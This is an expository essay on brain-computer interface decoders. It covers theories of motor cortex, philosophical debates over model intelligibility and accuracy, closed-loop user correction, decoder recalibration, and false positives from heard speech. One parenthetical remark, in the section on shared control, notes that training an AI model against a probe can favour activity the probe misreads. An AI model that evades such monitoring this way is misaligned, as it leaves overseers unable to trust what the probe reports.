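Muscle commands can produce cosine tuning too. Suppose a neuron drives two muscles equally, one pulling right and the other up, and each muscle's activity varies as the cosine of movement direction *θ*, peaking in the direction the muscle pulls. The neuron's rate then varies as cos *θ* + cos(*θ* − 90°), which equals √2 cos(*θ* − 45°). The neuron therefore has cosine tuning with a preferred direction of 45°, although neither muscle pulls that way.

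A third account drops the question of what each cell stands for. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) treated the motor cortex as a dynamical system, one whose present state largely determines what it does next:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = f(r) + u$$

Here *r* is the list of firing rates across the population, *f* is a rule that comes from the connections between the cells, and *u* is now the input from other parts of the brain. Preparing a movement sets the starting value of *r*. The activity then unfolds mostly by the rule *f* and produces the changing signals that the muscles need. The researchers recorded from monkeys making straight and curved reaches. When they plotted the population's activity along suitable axes, it rotated through part of a circle, in the same direction for different reaches, although reaching is not rhythmic.

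In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020) says that what the motor cortex encodes is still controversial. She cites a 2013 review by Shenoy, Sahani and Churchland for the view that motor cortex neurons represent nothing at all. On that view, the neurons might be roughly like an engine's camshaft, whose angle predicts exactly when each valve will open. The camshaft helps open the valves without representing them.

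Recordings of single cells do not easily settle whether motor cortex neurons signal direction, drive muscles or take part in a pattern that moves the arm, since neurons could look tuned to direction in all three cases. A decoder's designer can leave the question open because the decoder needs a dependable statistical relation between firing and movement, which would exist in any of these cases.

### Better decoders, same open question

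| Decoder | Built-in assumption about the motor cortex |
|---|---|
| Population vector (1986) | Each neuron's rate follows a cosine around a preferred direction, and the preferred directions are evenly spread |
| Kalman filter (in BCIs from 2006) | Each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of quantities such as position and velocity |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Some learnable relation connects recent activity to movement |

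Further down the table, the decoders' assumptions become weaker and their performance improves. Chirimuuta points out that both the population vector's assumptions are false. The Kalman filter kept the straight-line relation between movement and firing, and added a description of cursor movement that does not come from neuroscience.

David Sussillo and colleagues, in Krishna Shenoy's group, introduced the recurrent network decoder in 2012. They argued for it partly on the grounds that the nature of motor representation "remains an open question". They reasoned that whatever the cells represented was probably related non-linearly to arm movement, and a Kalman filter can't capture such a relation. Users reached their targets faster with the network. Shenoy was a leading advocate of one side of the dispute, but his laboratory's decoder did not depend on which side was right.

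In 2016 the same group showed that a recurrent network also coped better with day-to-day changes in the signals, because it could learn from months of old recordings. Suppose electrode 7 picks up a cell that prefers rightward movement on Monday, and by Thursday the array has shifted slightly and the electrode picks up one that prefers leftward movement. A linear decoder has one weight for that electrode, and fitting it to both days gives a weight near zero. A recurrent network can make the electrode's effect depend on the pattern across all the others, which also differs between the two days. The gain came from the amount of data and the flexibility of the function, and it required no theory of motor cortex.

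When Chirimuuta was writing, such networks had not yet been shown to work in patients' everyday use, partly because of the computing power they needed. Harrell has since used a small one to control his computer's cursor.

### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta takes this history as evidence of a trade-off. She starts from a test of intelligibility that the philosopher Henk de Regt adapted from physics. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. De Regt and Dennis Dieks argued that an oracle that predicted every observation correctly would not count as a scientific theory if nobody could grasp where its predictions came from.

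An engineer can predict what a population vector decoder will do without running it. If a neuron that prefers downward movement fires strongly and one that prefers leftward movement fires moderately, the decoded movement will be down and somewhat to the left. A Kalman filter takes a little more effort to predict, but more firing from a neuron that prefers rightward movement still pushes the estimate to the right, and an engineer can foresee that noisier recordings will make the cursor steadier but slower. The designers of a recurrent network know every weight in it and the rule that set them, but they can't describe how a neuron's firing relates to the speed of the intended movement until they run the network.

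Chirimuuta traces the difference to four features of the older models. They suggest how neurons might be wired together. Their assumptions about what the cells encode are explicit. They are linear or nearly linear, so output grows roughly in proportion to input. Their designers can also write down the function that turns inputs into outputs, whereas the network's function is implicit in its weights.

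She then argues that these features conflict with accuracy. The relation between firing and movement is complicated and non-linear, so a model that matches it closely will have many interacting terms, and one simple enough to understand will miss much of it. She concludes that models of this kind are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both".

Chirimuuta accepts that researchers may partly succeed in their efforts to work out how trained networks compute. But she argues that even the complete equation extracted from a network would have so many terms that reading it would not give a neuroscientist a feel for how the system behaves. She also accepts the awkward consequence that if the population vector offers more understanding than the network and rests on false assumptions, then understanding cannot require true beliefs about the brain. On her view, people can grasp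 something as complex as the brain only by simplifying and distorting it, and a false model can be "true enough" for a purpose.

It is doubtful that a model predicts better because it represents the brain's computation more accurately, as she takes it as reasonable to assume. Decoders can also improve for other reasons, and Li and colleagues found that a better model of the neurons was not always a better decoder. A network might outperform a Kalman filter because it smooths better, corrects for drifting electrodes, or has learned the typical shape of the movements it was trained on. In that case, the network contains less hidden knowledge of the motor cortex than she supposes, and engineers who chose it gave up little neuroscience. They did give up a decoder whose output they could anticipate, which matters to anyone who has to predict when it will fail.

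### Understanding a model and understanding the brain

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner grant that accurate models tend to be harder to understand, but deny that this limits what scientists can learn about the brain, because scientists want to understand the brain and use models as a means to that end. On their account, someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how one would.

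Their example has two modellers, Alice and Bob, who both want to predict the output of a system with five interacting factors. Bob adds two numbers together. He understands his model perfectly and predicts badly. Alice's model has five terms with different weights. She muddles the weights and always leaves out the fifth term, but she predicts much better. To put figures on this, suppose the true output is

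$$y = 0.8f_1 + 0.9f_2 + 0.7f_3 + 0.2f_4 + 0.1f_5$$

and all five factors equal 10, so that *y* is 27. Bob adds the first two and gets 20. Alice, on a day when she remembers the weights, gets 26. If the third factor then rises to 30, the true output becomes 41. Alice gets 40, and Bob still gets 20. Crook and Kästner conclude that partial understanding of a good model can be worth more than complete understanding of a poor one.

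A network can be hard to understand because training doesn't supply an explanation along with the weights, and because the explanation may be complicated once someone finds it. Sometimes researchers find an explanation that is simpler than they feared. A group around Chris Olah studied how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. The part responsible has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences, and they built a replacement by hand. Other researchers noticed that cells in a monkey's visual cortex responded to images similar to those that excite single units in InceptionV1, and proposed using such networks to generate hypotheses about the cells.

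This is a good argument against a trade-off in principle, but it is less convincing about decoders. Alice does well because her five terms approximate the system's five real factors, whereas it is disputed whether a network's internal numbers correspond to anything in the brain. Crook and Kästner's research programme also starts from networks trained to do what a brain does, such as recognising objects, whereas Harrell's speech decoder turns the activity of his speech motor cortex into phonemes. Someone who took the decoder apart would learn how to read that activity, which may reveal little about how his brain produces it. Crook and Kästner acknowledge that whether complex models will deepen understanding is an empirical question.

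### Maker's knowledge

Craver calls the ability to control a system a mark of understanding, but he is much less impressed by control through an implant. He argued this in a 2010 paper on prosthetic models, which Chirimuuta (2013) describes and disputes in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain*. Craver distinguishes three ways a model can be good. It has phenomenal validity if it turns inputs into outputs as the original does, mechanistic validity if its parts and their organisation resemble the original's, and affordance validity if it can take the original's place and do its job. A heart-lung machine keeps a patient alive without working like a heart or lungs, and a runner's prosthetic blade doesn't work like a leg.

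A BCI that moves a robotic arm has affordance validity. It shows that the motor cortex can drive an arm by this route, but Craver says it need not show how the cortex drives a person's biological arm. Engineers gain what he calls "maker's knowledge", knowledge of how the brain "might be made to work for us". Since many mechanisms could do the same job, success with one does little to identify the one the brain naturally uses. He describes this as "a blessing for engineers, and a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers".

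Edoardo Datteri had already raised a related worry about using implants as scientific instruments in *Simulation experiments in bionics* (2009). He discusses an experiment on the lamprey, an eel-like fish that keeps itself upright as it swims. Zelenin and colleagues had a hypothesis about how one pathway in its nervous system turns neural activity into corrective rolling movements. They disabled the pathway and replaced it with a machine that followed the hypothesised rule. The animal kept its balance about as well as before, so they concluded that the pathway follows that rule.

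The inference is sound only if the rest of the animal stayed the same. If its nervous system adapted to the machine, a wrong rule could have worked just as well. Datteri therefore argues that researchers must rule out such changes before drawing conclusions about the natural system. Motor cortex BCIs can't meet this condition because users' brains change as they learn to operate the device.

Chirimuuta answers that the condition would also disqualify much ordinary neuroscience. Vision researchers train their subjects to tell faint patterns apart, which changes the visual cortex. A BCI causes the same kind of changes as learning any motor skill. She also argues that Craver and Datteri look for only one kind of explanation, a description of a particular circuit. Some questions concern principles that hold across many circuits, such as whether single cells or whole populations control a movement.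 Miguel Nicolelis and Mikhail Lebedev drew several such principles from BCI research. One is that no single neuron carries enough information to control a movement reliably. They estimated that accurate control of a robotic limb takes around 50 neurons, though other groups have managed with fewer. Chirimuuta calls a model that captures such principles organisationally valid, and it can stay valid when circuits rearrange themselves.

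Her answer assumes that the brain doesn't start working in a radically different way once it has an implant. She acknowledges this and adds that there may be borderline cases. Datteri (2016), in *The epistemic value of brain-machine systems for the study of the brain*, replies that some of her criticisms overlook a difference in method. The scientists in the lamprey experiment wanted to learn about the part they had replaced, whereas in most BCI studies scientists use the device to stimulate the connected living tissue in an unusual way, in order to learn about that tissue.

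Both sides can be right about different questions. Nicolelis and Lebedev's principles came out of devices that already worked, so they aren't evidence that engineers needed to know them beforehand. Craver's distinction fits the engineers' position better, since a decoder has to work but doesn't have to resemble motor cortex.

### Decodable does not mean used

A working decoder proves that the recorded activity contains information about the movement or word it outputs. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that this doesn't show that the brain uses the activity to represent that movement or word, an inference they call the decoder's dictum. Their main target is brain imaging, where researchers fit a linear classifier to scans and often treat success as evidence of what a region represents. The usual defence of this inference is that a neuron also adds up weighted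 inputs, so other neurons can read whatever a linear classifier can.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning they exploit any difference between two sets of data. Their best example comes from the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists know that cells respond to the orientation of lines. Classifiers can tell from a brain scan which orientation a person is looking at. But the cells for different orientations lie in columns about 2 millimetres across, smaller than the smallest units the scanner measures, so the classifier can't be reading the columns directly. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations of what it does pick up, including uneven sampling of the columns and activity caused by the edges of the image. The classifier may be using different information about orientation than the brain does.

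A classifier's accuracy is not a reliable guide to what a brain region does. In one experiment, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. Nor does failure to decode information show that a region lacks it. In macaques, scans of certain face-responsive regions did not reveal whose face the animal was looking at, although recordings from single cells there showed strong signals of identity.

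A decoder can succeed even if it is built on the wrong representation. In a simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, features of the decimal form of numbers were enough to decode their binary form, because a fixed rule connects the two (six is 6 in decimal and 110 in binary). The motor cortex may be a similar case. If Todorov is right, its cells send muscle commands, and a direction decoder works because muscle commands are correlated with movement direction.

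The criticism doesn't apply to BCI engineers because they don't draw conclusions about the brain from their decoders. Ritchie and colleagues make this point, and add that brain imaging usually supports such conclusions no better than BCI research would.

### Where knowledge of the brain helped

Neuroscience still matters to decoder design, most basically because surgeons need to know where to operate, though the knowledge required is coarse. Andrew Schwartz, whose laboratory trained monkeys to feed themselves with a robotic arm, told a journalist that the exact placement of the electrodes in the arm area was not crucial, because the brain adapts. Placement has mattered more for speech. For the 2023 system that produced 62 words a minute, Willett and colleagues put half of their electrodes in area 6v of the motor cortex and half in area 44, part of Broca's area, which textbooks had long presented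 as a centre of speech production. The electrodes in area 44 carried almost no usable information about what the participant was trying to say, and the decoder relied on 6v. Established knowledge had guided the surgeons to the right part of the brain, but the recordings corrected it, and Harrell's surgeons later put all four of his arrays in the precentral gyrus.

Choosing phonemes as the decoder's output matters at least as much. A decoder that treated each word as a separate category would need examples of every word. With ten examples for each of 125,000 words, Harrell would have had to attempt 1.25 million words, which would take more than 370 hours of continuous speech at his average of 56 words a minute. A few hundred sentences contain the 39 phonemes of English many times over, and a decoder that recognises them can produce words that weren't in its training data. The idea comes from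 linguistics and doesn't require that cells in the motor cortex represent phonemes. Ritchie and colleagues' argument is a reason not to infer from the results that they do.

The dynamical account of motor cortex has also led to decoders. In *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces*, Kao, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2015) used equations of the same form as the Kalman filter's, but replaced the cursor's position and velocity with *z*<sub>t</sub>, a short list of numbers that summarises the state of the neural population. The filter's matrix *A* describes how that state tends to change from one moment to the next. If the spike counts jump to a pattern that rarely follows the previous one, the filter treats most of the jump as noise. A separate weighted sum turns *z*<sub>t</sub> into a cursor velocity. Monkeys controlled a cursor substantially better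 with this decoder than with a counterpart that left out the dynamics. The gain is evidence that the activity follows a regular course over time. The same would be true of cells that represented velocity, because velocity changes smoothly, so the gain doesn't show that the cells represent nothing.

The most direct test of whether scientific knowledge helps is a decoder called MINT (Mesh of Idealized Neural Trajectories), which Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) describe in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*. The team, which included Mark Churchland, who led the 2012 study of reaching, started from findings about neural geometry, the shape that a population's activity traces in a space where each axis is one neuron's firing rate. Research on the motor cortex suggests that the activity follows a limited set of paths through this space,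 and that these paths don't have the simple linear relation to movement that a Kalman filter assumes.

The MINT decoder stores a library of paths. During training, the software averages neural activity over repeated movements into smooth paths and records what the hand was doing at each point. In use, it finds the stored point at which the latest spikes would be most probable and outputs the corresponding movement, interpolating between neighbouring paths. For example, a neuron might fire twice in a short interval, when its average is 2 spikes at one stored point and 0.5 at another. If spike counts vary randomly around those averages (a Poisson distribution), two spikes have a probability of 0.27 at the first point and 0.08 at the second, which favours the first by a factor of about 3.6. Ten independent neurons with equally strong evidence would favour it by a factor of more than 300,000.

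Perkins and colleagues compared MINT with other decoders on recordings from monkeys. It outperformed the other interpretable methods in every comparison, and flexible machine-learning methods, including recurrent networks, in 37 of 42. These results count against Chirimuuta's claim that a decoder is either intelligible or accurate. MINT isn't linear, but its assumptions are explicit, a researcher can draw its paths, and anyone can predict that activity resembling a stored leftward reach will produce leftward movement.

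The result comes from an open-loop test on recorded movements, and closed-loop control can rank decoders differently. MINT also needs paths in its library that are close to the movements a person will attempt, and Chirimuuta expected the conflict between intelligibility and accuracy to be sharpest outside controlled experiments. MINT's designers know how it reaches its output, but the library doesn't explain why the motor cortex follows those paths.

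### Which knowledge was necessary

To build these devices, engineers needed to know roughly where in the brain to record and that cells there still respond when a paralysed person tries to move or speak. They also needed tasks that let them label the recorded activity with the person's intention, and output units that a person could give examples of in a reasonable time. Much of this is knowledge about movement, language and experimental method.

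Decoder engineers benefited from knowing how a neural population's activity changes over time, or which paths it follows, but they didn't need to know this. The knowledge substitutes for training data by ruling out in advance many interpretations of the activity that a flexible network would have to learn to reject. Without it, recurrent networks still beat linear decoders, and they or other flexible methods outperformed MINT in five of 42 comparisons. It also falls short of mechanistic understanding, because neither Kao's equations nor MINT's library identifies the cells and connections that make the activity change as it does.

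Engineers could fit decoders without settling the dispute over what the cells in motor cortex represent, because the fitting doesn't depend on the answer. Two engineers who disagreed completely about motor cortex would get the same weights if they fitted the same kind of decoder to the same recordings.

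## Why do decoders work when their assumptions about the brain are wrong?

A decoder with a false model of the motor cortex can still move a cursor where its user wants, mainly because the user can see the cursor going off course and correct for it. Many of a decoder's false assumptions about the brain produce a steady bend or drift in the cursor's path, and both people and monkeys are good at cancelling such errors.

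### Correcting a constant error

Suppose a decoder always sends the cursor 18.4° to the right of the direction the user intends, which is the error the population vector made with three unevenly spread neurons. In open loop, the user aims once and the cursor travels in a straight line. It passes within *d* sin 18.4°, or about 0.32*d*, of a target at distance *d*. For a target 85 millimetres away, the miss is 27 millimetres.

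In closed loop, the user keeps re-aiming from wherever the cursor has got to, so the cursor always moves at 18.4° to the line between it and the target. If its speed is *v* and the error is *θ*, it approaches the target at a rate of *v* cos *θ*, and the rest of its motion is sideways. The time it takes is therefore

$$t = \frac{d}{v\cos\theta}$$

A user who keeps re-aiming the cursor at the target can reach it despite any constant directional error below 90°. The cosine of 18.4° is 0.949, so with an error of that size the cursor follows a gentle curve and arrives about 5% later than with a perfect decoder. An error of 45° adds 41% to the time, and one of 60° doubles it. At 90° the cursor circles the target forever, and beyond 90° it moves away.

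The population vector always stays within this limit if the engineers have measured each neuron's tuning correctly. Its decoded movement is *P* = *Md*, where *d* is now the intended direction and *M* is the sum of the products *u*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> over all the neurons. The part of the movement that points in the intended direction is

$$d \cdot P = \sum_i (u_i \cdot d)^2$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every recorded neuron prefers a direction at right angles to *d*. So even if the preferred directions are very unevenly spread, the cursor will on average get closer to the target. The assumption that they are evenly spread is false, but a user can correct the errors it causes.

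The formula for the time leaves out the user's reaction time. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) found that activity in the motor cortex first reflected a new target 100 milliseconds after it appeared in one monkey and 133 milliseconds after in another. In 100 milliseconds, a cursor moving at 18 centimetres a second covers 18 millimetres. With 85 millimetres to go and an error of 18.4°, the direction to the target changes by only about 4° in that time, so a slightly outdated view does little harm. Closer in, the direction changes faster, but the target is also easier to hit. The cursor and target in these experiments each had a radius of 7 millimetres, so the cursor would hit if it headed within 9.5° of the target's centre from 85 millimetres away, or within 13.5° from 60 millimetres. A user who let the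 cursor travel 50 millimetres off course and then re-aimed only once would still hit.

### Decoders that differ offline and much less in use

Users can also learn a decoder's error and adjust their aim to cancel it. With the three neurons, someone who wants the cursor to move at 45° can aim at about 63°. Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009) simulated this kind of user in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop*. The simulated user knew how each aim would move the cursor and chose the one that, on average, sent it straight to the target. They left out corrections during the movement because too little was known about how people make them.

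A monkey then steered a cursor using 96 electrodes in its motor cortex, with blocks alternating between two decoders: the population vector and the optimal linear estimator, which corrects for unevenly distributed preferred directions. Reconstructions of recorded movements had suggested that the estimator would be much better, but the gap was far smaller when the monkey controlled the cursor. The results were closer to a simulation in which the user aimed to one side of the target to compensate for the decoder's bias than to one in which the user aimed straight at it.

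Chase and colleagues also tried versions of the estimator that model neural noise more realistically. The fullest version allows for noise that neurons share. For 30 neurons, it requires estimating 465 variances and covariances, usually from a few dozen calibration movements. Errors in these estimates could make the theoretically best decoder worse than simpler ones. A simple but false assumption, such as equal noise in all neurons, can therefore work better than a true one that requires more data than the engineers have.

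Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*, identified which assumptions matter. They reconstructed 88 of a monkey's arm movements with nine decoders. The decoders differed in how they smoothed the output and in their assumptions about preferred directions, the shape of the tuning curve and the noise in the spike counts. The table gives the average squared error in velocity for three of the decoders, in hundredths of (metres per second)².

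| Decoder | 66 cells | 30 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | 3.78 |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Kalman filter | 1.02 | 1.39 |

In offline tests, the assumption that cells' preferred directions are evenly spread and the method of smoothing made the most difference. The assumed shape of the tuning curve mattered little because the cells' real tuning was broad enough for a cosine to fit tolerably. In simulations with much narrower tuning, decoders that assumed a cosine performed worse.

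The same monkey then used three of the decoders to steer a cursor, in 22 sessions that each compared two of them. The population vector's offline error had been 60% larger than the estimator's, but the two now matched on path length, path variability and evenness of cursor speed. The monkey reached the targets slightly sooner with the population vector. The third decoder smoothed its output in the same way as a Kalman filter, and its paths were about 10% shorter than those of the other two.

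Koyama and colleagues concluded that users compensate for a decoder's bias but not for its noise. Users can correct a bias because it is still there when they react. Random jitter changes with every reading, about thirty times a second in these experiments, so by the time a monkey responds to one error, the decoder has produced three or four more. The evidence comes from one animal, and the researchers note that they never rewarded it for keeping the cursor steady, so it might have learned to reduce the jitter if they had.

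Engineers who test a decoder only on recordings may choose the wrong one. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (Willett, Young et al., 2019) cites a study in which a Kalman filter reconstructed movements best when it counted spikes over 150 milliseconds, but users controlled a cursor best with 20-millisecond windows, probably because they could correct the cursor sooner.

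The user's understanding of the decoder can also be wrong. Golub and colleagues used each monkey's neural activity to estimate where it expected the cursor to go, and found that the mismatch between this expectation and the decoder's output explained about 65% of movement errors. The monkeys still succeeded in nearly all trials, usually within a second.

### Learning a fixed decoder over days

The errors in those comparisons were modest. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, tested what happens when a user practises every day with a decoder that never changes. They recorded neurons while two monkeys moved an arm, then fitted a linear decoder to predict shoulder and elbow angles from 15 neurons in one animal and 10 in the other. They then restrained the arm, let the decoder drive a cursor, and kept its weights fixed for up to 19 days.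 They used only neurons they could identify again each day, so any improvement had to come from the monkeys.

At first the cursor wandered, but both animals improved steadily. The one that practised for 19 days performed at a stable level after day 8, and by then it was accurate from the first minutes of each session. Its neurons' tuning changed while it was learning, but 14 of the 15 kept their preferred directions from day 9 to day 19.

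The researchers then gave this monkey a decoder with shuffled weights, using a new set of 41 neurons. Shuffling left the decoder unable to reconstruct arm movements from recordings. Yet from the third day to the eighth, the monkey got 94% of trials right and took an average of 2.5 seconds to reach a target. This is strong evidence that a decoder can work without a correct model of the brain, although it comes from one animal doing one task, with up to ten seconds allowed for each target.

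When neurons fire in related ways, regression can find several sets of weights that predict arm movements about equally well. Yet when Ganguly and Carmena replaced a practised decoder with one fitted on another day, accuracy dropped until they put the old one back. When they refitted the decoder every day, performance varied more and the neurons' tuning did not settle. After four days of practice with both an old and a new decoder, a monkey got at least 97.5% of trials right with either, and 9 of its 15 neurons were tuned differently depending on which decoder was running.

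The monkeys could have done this by aiming away from the target or by changing how individual neurons fire. *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* describes a test of a decoder in which four neurons each pushed the cursor in a direction the researchers had assigned arbitrarily. Aiming away from the target should rotate the tuning of most neurons together, including those that don't drive the cursor, but this happened in only one of eight assignments. In most assignments, the preferred directions of the driving neurons shifted, on average towards their assigned directions. In all eight, the firing of these neurons also varied more strongly on average.

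### Mappings that the brain does not learn in a day

Some decoders are much harder to learn than a shuffled one. Kalaska (2019) explains in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* that neurons don't vary independently because they share inputs and are connected to one another. The population's activity therefore stays close to a region in the space of firing rates, called the intrinsic manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

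Suppose the firing rates of two neurons always rise and fall together. A decoder that moves the cursor according to the sum of the rates is easy to use. If it uses the difference, re-aiming won't move the cursor until the user learns to fire one neuron without the other.

Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested this with monkeys in 2014. At the start of each session, they identified the manifold from the animals' usual activity. They then changed the decoder so that the monkeys had to either use familiar patterns for different movements or produce patterns outside the manifold. In an NICHD press release, Sadtler compared the change to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand. The monkeys easily relearned to move the cursor with familiar patterns but had much more trouble with unfamiliar ones. The Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes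 a follow-up, which found that in the short term monkeys reuse the activity patterns they already have.

Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, put the time for learning inside the manifold at minutes to hours. Monkeys did not learn outside the manifold in a single session, but they did in later work when researchers introduced the change gradually over several days. The manifold therefore limits how fast a user can adapt, and practice can extend it.

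Feulner and Clopath offer an explanation based on a simulated motor cortex. When every simulated neuron received a correct signal of how it should change, the network learned both kinds of decoder equally well. A real brain receives no such signal and has to work out from the cursor's movements which neurons are responsible for an error. The simulated network could estimate this from about six movements when the decoder change was inside the manifold. When the change was outside it, the estimate failed completely, and the network learned only if the change came in small steps. Other models attribute the difference to the amount of rewiring needed, or to changes in the signals that the motor cortex receives from elsewhere. Experiments have not yet settled which explanation is right.

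### Adapting the decoder to the user

Engineers can refit the decoder while the user is controlling it, instead of waiting for the user to learn. Getting labels is difficult because when someone steers a cursor freely, there is no record of the velocity they intended at each moment.

ReFIT, short for recalibrated feedback intention-trained Kalman filter, gets its training labels from the task. Vikash Gilja and colleagues introduced it in 2012 in work with monkeys. The user first steers a cursor with an ordinary decoder. The software then rotates each decoded velocity in the recording to point at the target, sets it to zero whenever the cursor was on the target, and refits the decoder to these corrected velocities.

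Suppose the target was at 45° and the decoder sent the cursor at 27° with a speed of 10 centimetres a second. ReFIT labels the neural activity at that moment as 10 centimetres a second at 45°. After enough of these corrections, the decoder turns the same activity into movement in the right direction, even if nobody knows that the preferred directions were uneven. The method assumes that the user wants to go straight to the target and stop there. This is easier to check than an assumption about neurons, and is usually close to true in a task with marked targets.

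Harrell's cursor network was trained with the same assumption. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* also used it. In that study, a paralysed man moved the fingers of a virtual hand, and the researchers refined his decoder by treating any decoded movement away from the target as an error. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* (Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena, 2016) replaced the straight-line rule with a model of the user as an efficient controller who adjusts to what the cursor is doing.

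*Advantages of closed loop calibration* compared decoders fitted during use with decoders fitted in open loop, in people with tetraplegia, and found an advantage for fitting during use even when other factors, such as the amount of data, were the same. ReFIT has also worked well in people. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested it with two people with ALS and one with a spinal injury. When copying sentences, their best average rates were 31.6, 13.5 and 39.2 correct characters a minute, compared with 9.4 in the best earlier report without word completion. Not all of this improvement came from ReFIT, because two of the three also had a new decoder for clicks, and the researchers designed the sessions to measure peak performance rather than reliability.

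The sessions also included short blocks for estimating bias, a constant velocity that the decoder adds whatever the user intends. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* (Inoue, Mao and colleagues, 2018) traces one source of bias to a wrong assumption about tuning. Many neurons fire faster during quick movements in any direction, and the cosine model has no term for this. In a simulation, a neuron with a true baseline of 30 spikes a second appeared to have a baseline of 32.5 and a modulation of 2.41. When the hand is still and the neuron fires at 30, the population vector formula gives (30 − 32.5)/2.41, or about −1. The decoder therefore treats baseline firing as movement directly opposite to the neuron's preferred direction. These false contributions cancel out if preferred directions are evenly spread; otherwise, the cursor drifts while the user is trying to keep it still.

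Drift causes the most trouble near a target, where the user slows down. If the cursor drifts left at 5 millimetres a second and the user tries to move it right at the same speed, it stops short. Engineers can remove a steady drift without finding its cause. Over a few minutes of movements to targets on all sides, the intended velocities should average about zero, so the software can subtract the average of the decoder's output. This assumption is again about the user, and it would fail for someone who spent those minutes scrolling down a page.

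### Modelling the user and the decoder together

Refitting a decoder doesn't necessarily give it the best gain and smoothing. Gain sets how fast the cursor moves for a given signal, and smoothing sets how much each new reading changes the cursor's velocity. A high gain gets the cursor to the target quickly but makes it hard to stop there, while heavy smoothing lets it stop cleanly but makes it slow to start. The best settings depend on the task. Willett and colleagues simulated a user whose decoder went through repeated ReFIT-style refitting. The first refits left the gain too low for large targets and too high for small ones, which the cursor orbited. With further rounds, the gain kept falling and the smoothing kept rising, but the settings did not reach their best values.

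They therefore built a model of the user and decoder as one system, with no neurons in it. The simulated user sees the cursor after a delay, estimates where it is now, pushes it towards the target, and brakes to avoid overshooting. The model then adds random decoding noise and applies the decoder's gain and smoothing.

Willett and colleagues tested the model on 134 blocks of cursor control by three people with paralysis. For each of the 15 sessions, they fitted it to one block and used it to predict performance in the others, which had different gain and smoothing. Its predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each of four measures, including the time to reach a target and the straightness of the path. They also used the model to design a new way of scaling the cursor's speed, which shortened the time to reach targets for both people who tried it. Because the amount of noise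 changed from day to day, they had to fit the model to new data for each session.

A model that predicts the effect of changing the gain meets part of Craver's standard for understanding. It explains how the user and decoder work together, but not how the motor cortex produces the signal.

### What shared control requires

Control depends on both the decoder and the brain's adaptation to it. When Ganguly and Carmena replaced a decoder that a monkey had mastered with another that was just as accurate on recordings, the monkey did badly. A decoder that was useless on recordings worked once a monkey had practised with it. Accuracy on recordings therefore doesn't measure how well a monkey can learn to use a decoder.

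This kind of control requires a user who wants the decoder to succeed. The monkeys worked for drops of liquid, and the people in these trials wanted to type. ReFIT depends on this, because if someone deliberately steered away from the targets, it would label their activity wrongly and the refitted decoder would get worse. (Developers who train an AI model against a probe can create the opposite situation, in which training favours activity that the probe misreads.)

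The user also has to see what the decoder is doing. People can feel where their own arm is, but *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* points out that a BCI changes this sense of the body's position as well as the route for commands. A person steering a cursor relies on sight, so if the screen went blank, even a practised user couldn't correct an error that first appeared that day.

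Finally, the user has to be able to correct errors quickly compared with how long the task takes. A reach with a cursor lasts about a second and a monkey responds in just over a tenth of a second, which leaves time for several corrections on the way. Speech allows much less correction, because Harrell sees a word only after he has attempted it and can't adjust it while he is saying it. His speech decoder has to get most words right the first time, which is one reason it depends so heavily on training data and a language model.

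## Where do decoders fail, and what makes them safe enough to use?

A user can correct a decoder that misreads an attempt to speak or move. Producing output when the user is attempting neither is a worse failure, and it can happen because the speech motor cortex is also active when people listen, read or talk to themselves. Researchers can also be wrong about what a decoder reads. Some systems that seemed to decode speech got part or all of their accuracy from sound leaking into the cables or from a language model.

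### Hearing someone else speak

Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested whether heard speech could set off a speech decoder. Their five participants had epilepsy and could speak normally, and each had a grid of electrodes on the surface of the brain, over the area that moves and senses the face. They spoke or silently mouthed the syllables do, re, mi, fa, so, la and ti, and in a separate task watched and heard a woman say them. The researchers trained a classifier on the brain recordings from the speaking task to label each segment as one of the seven syllables or as rest.

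On the recordings of spoken syllables, the classifier labelled 85.1% of segments correctly and mistook rest for speech less than 1% of the time. The researchers then ran it on the listening task, in which participants heard syllables but did not speak, so any speech it detected was a false positive. It classified 36.6% of the heard syllables as the participant's own speech. It made this mistake on 3 of 70 syllables for one participant and 65 of 70 for another. A classifier fitted to mouthed syllables, which are closer to what a paralysed user can produce, made the mistake 27.7% of the time.

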